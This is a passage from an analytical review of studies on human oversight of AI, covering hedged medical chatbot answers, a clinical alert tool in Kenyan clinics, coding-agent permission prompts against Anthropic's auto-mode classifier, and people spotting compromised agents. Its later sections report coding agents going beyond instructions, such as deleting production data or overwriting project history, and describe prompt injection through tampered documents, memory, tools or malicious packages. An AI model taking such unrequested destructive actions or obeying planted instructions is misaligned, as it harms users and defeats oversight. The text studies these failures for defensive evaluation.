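Field experiments could provide better evidence, but there seem to be very few. Kireyev writes that the effect of refusals on whether users leave is "unmeasured on any production model", and gives two reasons. To test the effect of refusing, a company would have to answer some risky requests it would normally refuse, and businesses that build products on another company's model can't adjust its refusals.

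A company avoids the first problem if it tests only the wording of its refusals. It could refuse the same requests as before and randomly vary the wording, much as Google did with Chrome's certificate warning, then count how many people finish a related task or return the next day. It would still have to ask some users what happened. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which combined chat transcripts with users' notes on the outcome, describes a user who became frustrated and fell back on simple tasks, although the transcript looked productive and the user's rating was positive.

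The company could ask people in distress for permission to contact them a week later to find out whether they had spoken to anyone. Those who agreed would probably be doing better than those who didn't, but the company could still compare two refusal wordings if similar numbers agreed after each wording. Follow-up questions would be much less useful for dangerous requests, because someone who found the answer elsewhere would have good reason not to say so.

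## Chatbot medical advice with invented symptoms and real patients

A chatbot can include a warning in its answer to a medical question, such as "I'm not sure, but...". Unlike a refusal, this still gives users an answer to act on. The warning helps only if users check the doubtful answers and still trust the sound ones.

### Hedged answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 American crowdworkers answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The other three also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chosen the questions so that half the answers were wrong. One of the three groups saw plain answers. For the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm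 not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

People who saw plain answers agreed with them 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People without the AI got 74% right. Nearly all of them searched the internet, compared with only 19% of those who saw plain answers.

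The apparent advantage of answering without the AI depends on how often the AI was wrong. On the questions it got wrong, 33% of people with plain answers were correct, compared with 48% of those with first-person hedges and 65% of those without the AI. On the questions it got right, the figures were 89%, 90% and 78%. Reweighting these figures for a lower error rate gives a rough estimate of how people would do with a more accurate system.

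| Share of AI answers that are wrong | No AI | AI with plain answers | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% correct | 61% correct | 69% correct |
| 10% | 77% correct | 83% correct | 86% correct |

The top row differs slightly from the reported results because the researchers estimated overall accuracy with a separate statistical model. If one answer in ten is wrong, the AI helps people instead of harming them, and the benefit of hedging shrinks from 8 points to 3. People are equally accurate with plain AI answers and with no AI when about a quarter of the answers are wrong. The calculation assumes people would check answers as often as they did in the experiment. They would probably check less if errors were rare, much as people seem to miss more phishing emails when few arrive.

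The hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers, and they made people less likely to answer correctly when the AI was right. In the group with impersonal hedges, people were correct 95% of the time when the AI gave a right answer plainly, but 83% when it hedged. A standing disclaimer under the text box is an extreme case, since it appears with every answer and so doesn't help people tell which ones to doubt.

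The wording of a hedge can matter a great deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Every figure in the paper's list is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. People in Kim's first-person group agreed with 73% of the hedged answers, but agreement differs from reliance because someone who looks up a doubtful answer may end up agreeing with it. Still, the results are too far apart for either to be a safe estimate of how often patients would heed a hedge.

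Asking people whether they checked an answer's sources is not a good substitute for watching them. Kim's participants said they had used the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked on a link for only about one-third. Some may have read only the titles.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. How often hedges appear may matter here too, as it did for the "unable to answer" messages that Nahar and colleagues tested. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guidance page for designers, suggests first-person hedges based on Kim's experiment, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

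### Models alone and people using them

Kim and colleagues noted that people might act differently if they were asking about their own symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), came a little closer to this by asking 1,298 British adults to imagine that they were ill. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five next steps, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

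The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models. In another test, a model played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
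|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using one of these models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. All groups chose the right next step roughly 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

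On their website, Bean and colleagues summarize the result as "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". This is true of naming conditions but not of choosing a next step, which usually matters more to the patient. Someone who goes straight to the hospital with a sudden, severe headache has done the right thing even if she has never heard of a bleed on the brain. The gap between the models and their users was also much smaller for choosing a next step than for naming conditions, and Llama 3 by itself was not significantly better at choosing one than the people using it.

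The transcripts help explain why users named so few relevant conditions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, well below their scores when given the whole scenario. Users then often left the relevant conditions that the models had mentioned out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that users listed afterwards, 39% were relevant, little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

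The models ranked differently at each stage. Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often when it worked alone, Command R+ mentioned one most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed the most afterwards. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer who chose a model by its solo score would have had little reason to expect better results from users.

### Why simulated patients were a poor guide

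Having a model play the patient is much cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients did better than people at both naming conditions and choosing the next step. They also mostly failed to show which scenarios people find hard, which makes the error more serious than a constant overestimate. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for the next step, real users scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios.

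The simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a scenario with a model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one. The same model played every patient with the same instructions, so ten runs were more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people.

The simulated patients probably also had too much medical knowledge, because instructing a model to have none does not remove what it learned in training about which symptoms matter. The real participants left out important symptoms, and several mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One seems to have withheld information on purpose and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. A simulation would need to reproduce these habits in about the right proportions to predict how people would do.

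Models' scores on exam questions did not predict the results well either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

### Reading about symptoms and having them

One objection to the study is that nobody in it was ill, so it may underestimate how much chatbots help real patients. In the gallstones scenario, one participant never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. A real patient with pain under her ribs would be unlikely to leave out where it hurts. She could also answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and she would have a better reason to keep asking than a volunteer earning £2.25.

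The control group had no real symptoms either, so invented symptoms should distort the comparison between chatbots and other sources less than they distort the accuracy rates. But they may still distort it somewhat. Unlike an ordinary search engine, a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, so having real symptoms may help chatbot users more.

Other features of the scenarios made the task easier than real life. Doctors had picked out the symptoms and described them in plain language. They had chosen common conditions and revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right next step. A real patient has to notice her symptoms and decide which to mention. She may be frightened or embarrassed, and doctors may disagree about her case. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their participants did not feel the urgency and stress of a serious illness.

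*Safe for Whom?* provides some evidence that the details people leave out affect how safe a chatbot's advice is for them. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading chatbots. For the most vulnerable users, the rating fell from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale when the rater knew the user's circumstances. The gap did not close when the researchers added to the questions the personal details that people said they would be most likely to disclose. The size of the drop is uncertain because the users were invented and nobody checked the ratings against those of human experts. But a patient who doesn't mention that she lives alone or has a chronic illness may get advice that is safe for others but not for her.

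The transcripts from the Oxford study allow a partial test of the objection. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message lacked information needed to identify the condition, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Real patients might well leave out less. A relevant condition came up about 26 percentage points less often in the conversations than when the model worked alone, and more than 30 points less often in users' final answers than in the conversations. Being ill would probably help less with the second, larger drop, though a patient might recognize her own illness in a list more readily than someone who has only read about it. The lack of real symptoms could therefore explain part of the gap between the models and their users, but probably not most of it.

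All three models date from 2024. Newer models would do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. The researchers used scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and they recommend more realistic tests once chatbots succeed on the scenarios.

### Alerts during real visits

Clinicians have similar objections to studies in which they are the participants. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, by Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs with the help of an AI system. One specialist, who would normally see the patient and consider factors such as age, smoking and braces, said, "We don't actually work this way." Participants also said they would use the AI mainly for difficult cases, not for one picture after another.

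Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tested an AI warning system on clinicians during their normal work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report the results from nearly 40,000 visits. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As they fill in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends their notes to GPT-4o, which returns one of three signals:

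- A green check mark means that it found no problem.
- A yellow bell indicates a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red alert is a pop-up about a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it to continue, but doesn't have to change anything.

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The tool also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen and could tell how often problems disappeared without any warning. Neither the browser telemetry nor the workplace phishing tests could show this. 108 doctors who knew nothing about the study graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

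The first month was a trial period in which clinicians had initial training but no further encouragement. The table shows how much lower error rates were for clinicians with the tool than for those without it.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% lower | 32% lower |
| Choosing tests | 14% lower | 10% lower |
| Diagnosis | 6% lower (not significant) | 16% lower |
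| Treatment | 4% lower (not significant) | 13% lower |

The later figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

### What changed after the first month

Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which they called "left in red". At first, the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. The managers reviewed the alerts and found that most were sound. They then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches, discussed cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care, and told clinicians how their rates compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't.

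During the first month, Penda also revised the alerts and fixed a delay that had kept them from appearing in time. Since all clinicians with the tool got both the coaching and these changes, the study can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of practice. An infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit in that first month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

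Testing before the launch had not revealed the delay, because it arose only when many clinicians used the tool at once. The timing of the alerts had caused an earlier problem. Penda first tried checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable changing it. Doctors working through written cases don't have this problem, because they have no patient to explain a plan to.

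A one-session study would probably have missed most of this. Volunteers with a working tool and nothing else to do might have heeded most of the red alerts, so the researchers would not have learned that clinicians ignored so many during their first month of real use. They would also have missed what clinicians learned over time. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 45–50% among the others, which suggests that clinicians with the tool had begun to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. However, among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate worsened again toward the end.

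The reductions in errors may overstate the benefit to patients, because the doctors graded only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a clinician who records an examination she would have done anyway gets a better grade without treating the patient differently. Rating clinicians by their unresolved alerts also gives them a reason to write whatever clears the alert. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, and the difference was not significant. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

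### The later trial

A second trial began at Penda four days after the first study ended, this time mainly to measure what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

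The raw and adjusted results have opposite signs, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. For example, one clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more, so the tool may help a little but is unlikely to help a lot. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used the tool in the earlier study, which would make the two groups more alike if they remembered what they had learned from it.

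Experts again gave better grades to notes written with the tool, with 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. But there was no clear change in several things clinicians did, such as prescribing antibiotics to patients with a fever (76% with the tool and 79% without). This fits the suspicion that part of the improvement was only in the notes, although the comparison covers just 315 patients.

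The researchers added no incentives to use the tool. A panel examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered 72% of their decisions unjustified. Penda's "left in red" rate would have missed many of the partial responses, because an alert that turns yellow after a small correction no longer counts as unresolved.

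A 14-day follow-up can also miss benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have missed the defect. If she had sent the child home, the trial might not have recorded a treatment failure within two weeks. Deaths and hospital admissions are more meaningful measures, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

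## Approving the commands of coding agents

Clinicians at Penda saw a red alert only when AI Consult had found a serious problem. Coding agents ask permission for many routine actions, so a programmer who supervises one sees mostly harmless requests.

A coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as editing a file. A surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. The program can pause before an action and show the user an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, shows this prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user can approve the action, refuse it or turn off future prompts for such commands.

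Most of these prompts explain very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, found that the typical prompt in commercial products is a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file and was shown a dense line of code with error checks and a search. A short command can be just as hard to judge. Approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code setup.py contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

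Users who answer many approval prompts may stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user for permission.

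### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment supporting the decision. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and gave them an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

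Anthropic reports the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a split of 800 to 6. The testers would also have added little as a second check. They refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

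The experiment avoids two common faults of the phishing studies. Each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session, whereas half the emails in many phishing studies are fake. The testers were also busy with coding work and had no hint that the prompts mattered.

The study's main weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. They may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, much as some bank customers may have felt safe in a Harvard classroom. They may also have approved the command to finish the job. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would at home.

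Anthropic also doesn't make clear how much the testers knew about programming. Its article calls them "professional testers", but its chart's caption calls them "paid developers". Someone who doesn't understand a command can't be expected to refuse it, so a group with less training than Claude Code's usual users would make human review look worse than it is. The article doesn't list the commands either.

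It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but figures from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts in real use, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March tests. If these rates also applied in the experiment, the testers' sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, close to the 0.9 in Canfield's phishing test, and the classifier's would be about 3.9. The classifier would then be much better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, not just more likely to block commands in general.

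There seems to be little published criticism of the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people who must constantly click "OK" won't keep an agent safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second, malicious package to fetch some files. The command looks routine, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. A person reading it would presumably miss the danger too.

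### Whether attention fell during the session

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic concludes that people did worse as sessions got longer, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been different kinds of people from those who had answered five. For example, someone who approves every prompt immediately gets through more of them in an hour than someone who reads them.

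Suppose that careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 5%, and that neither group changes during the session. If 80% of the testers who saw the command early were careful and all those who saw it late were hasty, the catch rate would be 17% early and 5% late, matching Anthropic's figures without any fatigue. The classifier's flat rate makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognize, but it isn't evidence about the people who saw them.

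Removing unimportant prompts should help users catch more of the remaining dangerous commands if prompts tire people out, but it may not if some people are hasty from the start. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each prompt made the next approval more likely, and found that the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed strength of the fatigue. Researchers could measure that strength by randomly assigning testers to see the dangerous command early or late.

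### How wrong the human rate could be

Nobody seems to have measured how much more carefully programmers check commands when their own work is at risk. The 2007 bank study is a rough proxy. The odds of stopping at its warning page were about three times as high for customers using their own accounts as for role players.

The testers refused 143 commands and approved 910, so the odds of refusal were 0.157. Tripling those odds gives 0.47, which corresponds to a catch rate of 32%. The table shows catch rates for other odds ratios, calculated in the same way.

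| Assumed effect of having something to lose (odds ratio) | Human catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 13.6% |
| 3 (estimate from the bank study) | 32% |
| 9 (upper end of a rough 95% interval for that estimate) | 59% |
| 51 (needed to match the classifier) | 89% |

This is only an illustration, because a bank's warning page is not an approval prompt and the testers were not playing an invented person. The bank estimate is also so imprecise that its interval includes the possibility of no effect. Still, even the largest effect compatible with the bank data would leave people far behind the classifier, so the classifier's lead looks reliable for commands like these, whose text makes the danger clear. The 13.6% catch rate does not look reliable, and a company shouldn't assume that its own engineers would catch the same share.

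The ranking is less certain when the danger depends on what the user wanted. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. It missed 17% of them, or about nine, with a rough 95% interval of 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) is not permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the approval prompt has an advantage over the classifier because she knows what she meant.

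The 52 cases can't show how large that advantage is. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. People therefore caught some of the cases by definition, and any that nobody noticed are missing.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that serve real customers) themselves. This advice makes sense only if people are much more careful when they know that a mistake would have serious consequences, and so catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands they caught elsewhere.

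### Trials in which bad requests were common

Two other experiments from 2026 found much higher human catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

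*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

These results are compatible with the 13.6%, because bad requests made up 39% of the actions in one trial and 50% in the other, and reviewing actions was the participants' whole task. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language. Predictions based on either trial would probably be far too optimistic about how often busy programmers catch a rare bad command.

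The two trials also counted different things as failures. The seven unrequested actions in Yan's trial included calling the airport to confirm a flight and posting publicly that the user was traveling. Of the participants asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call and 21% allowed the post. Many may have welcomed the call. If it is excluded, these participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions instead of 60%.

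Another group in Yan's trial had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them, so this design stopped no more of them than asking about every action did. Even with a good classifier, then, protection depends on how people answer the questions it refers to them. Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions instead of referring them, but the agent may then ask the user to allow a blocked action. Anthropic's experiment counted every blocked action as caught and didn't test whether users would then allow it.

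A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually (95% interval 8 to 32 points). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Some may have relaxed because they thought their rules were protecting them. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned all of the later recruits to this group to increase its size.

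Hossain and colleagues were mainly testing whether a better prompt helps. The table shows results for 20 people per design.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
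| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People refused more of the unsafe requests when they had more information, though they also refused slightly more of the safe ones. The last two designs contained the same facts, and the difference between their results could be due to chance.

The benefit depends on people taking the extra time to read the prompts. At the median speeds, 50 prompts would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the last design. A volunteer who answers 12 requests may read them all, but many hospital employees closed their phishing training within 10 seconds, and programmers may treat long prompts the same way. This could shrink the advantage of the more informative designs in daily use, or even reverse the ranking if longer prompts lead more people to switch prompts off.

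### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve them without reading them.

Most commands are safe, so an approval rate doesn't measure how often users make mistakes. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses only that one and approves 99.9%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 in 1,000, and the dangerous one may not be among them. The rate may have risen from 93% because users have become careless or because the agent now proposes fewer commands they dislike.

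Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they have little reason to refuse a harmless command that is part of work they have already agreed to. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't measure how much less carefully people read permission prompts.

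People who often reject an agent's plans don't necessarily judge them independently, either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with a coding agent's help. For each of several decisions with two defensible options, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor, without telling the analysts. The analysts took the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Neither option was wrong, so the analysts weren't failing to catch errors. But more than half of them considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, so asking users whether they made up their own minds is a poor test of oversight.

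Users can also supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most interruptions probably had little to do with preventing harm, and an interruption can come too late to stop a deletion.

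### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

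The result points in the same direction as the experiment's, and the harm was real, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so people may have used it more often where a mistake could do serious damage. Harm could then differ between the sessions even if both kinds of review were equally good.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If, for example, each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones. Auto mode would then have the lower percentage but slightly more harm. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

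The grading may also have favored auto mode. A user in Manual mode might knowingly approve a deletion that she hadn't requested but was happy to see, and the grading model could still count it as unrequested harm.

A field experiment could avoid most of these problems. When Anthropic changed the default, it could have changed it for only a random half of the users who had never chosen a mode, then compared serious incidents across all sessions in each half. Some users would have switched modes, but the comparison would still have been fair if every user was counted under the default they received.

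Such an experiment would also have included people who don't review commands. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Without the classifier, these users' commands would often go unreviewed, so auto mode is a clearer improvement for them than for people who read the permission prompts.

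### What programmers report

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

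More than three-quarters of the practitioners surveyed said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain special privileges. Yet only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers may have taken less care than practitioners do with their own work, or practitioners may overestimate their vigilance. In Salerno's survey, 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, which suggests that people take more care when the stakes are higher. But people can also exaggerate their caution, as Kim's participants seem to have done when they reported checking sources.

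Higher stakes may not reliably make people careful. Another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of agent action without close review. Those who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven kinds this way more often than other developers did. They may use agents more or work in better-protected environments, so this doesn't show that high stakes cause carelessness.

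Wu and colleagues also found that 61% of the developers who carefully review most of an agent's code often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant. Experiments on how well people review code therefore can't replace experiments on approval prompts. The percentages are uncertain because they rely on self-reports and because the researchers excluded 251 of 583 submissions that were completed too quickly.

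### What incident reports add

Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which covered 13 products between February 2024 and March 2026. Some reports described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, while others described flaws not yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then used an AI agent to label the full set and reviewed its work.

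They judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information for a sensible decision. A few reports fell into both groups.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how often either problem occurs, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a bad command they refused, and the reports don't include the number of sessions that went well. But the reports describe failures that Anthropic's experiment left out. Many users in the reports had turned prompts off, while the experiment's testers had to answer every prompt. Some of the commands in the reports looked harmless, while those in the experiment were clearly dangerous. An experiment on harmless-looking commands would have to measure both whether people read the prompt and what they can learn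 from it, especially if an attacker controls the agent and tries to make a harmful action look routine.

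## Noticing a compromised agent in a simulated workplace

An attacker who controls an agent doesn't have to deceive the user directly, because the agent presents the manipulated result as finished work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the manipulation. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace where participants do office tasks with an agent that the researchers have secretly compromised.

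The 303 participants were crowdworkers, and most used AI frequently or every day. Each did three of nine tasks in about 40 minutes. In one, the participant played a hiring manager choosing the best candidate from a set of résumés. Others involved answering email, comparing travel options or reviewing code, with lifelike materials such as a working email program. In every task, the researchers had tampered with something the agent relied on, such as a document, its memory or one of its tools. The agent might then favor the wrong candidate, overstate a price or give away private information.

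### What participants noticed

Each participant received one of three warnings. After the tasks, they said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing.

- With a one-time notice at the start, participants noticed 8.6% of attacks.
- With a small reminder beside every reply, they noticed 20.0%.
- With an alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious, they noticed 25.0%.

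Participants correctly described 2.7% of attacks with the one-time notice and 17.2% with the alert.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of attacks. No whole number of people in a group of 183 rounds to 8.6%, but 47 of the 549 attacks they faced does. Of all 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once. Li and colleagues also describe three groups of about 100, but their results fit the sizes they give elsewhere of 183, 60 and 60.

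No participant worked with an uncompromised agent, so the false alarm rate is unknown. If people find something questionable in 8% of an uncompromised agent's work, then a rate of 8.6% means they hardly noticed the attacks. The 2.7% figure is more informative because those participants had to describe what was wrong. Without a false alarm rate, the alert is also hard to judge, since someone who has just dismissed a pop-up about suspicious output may answer "yes" because of the pop-up.

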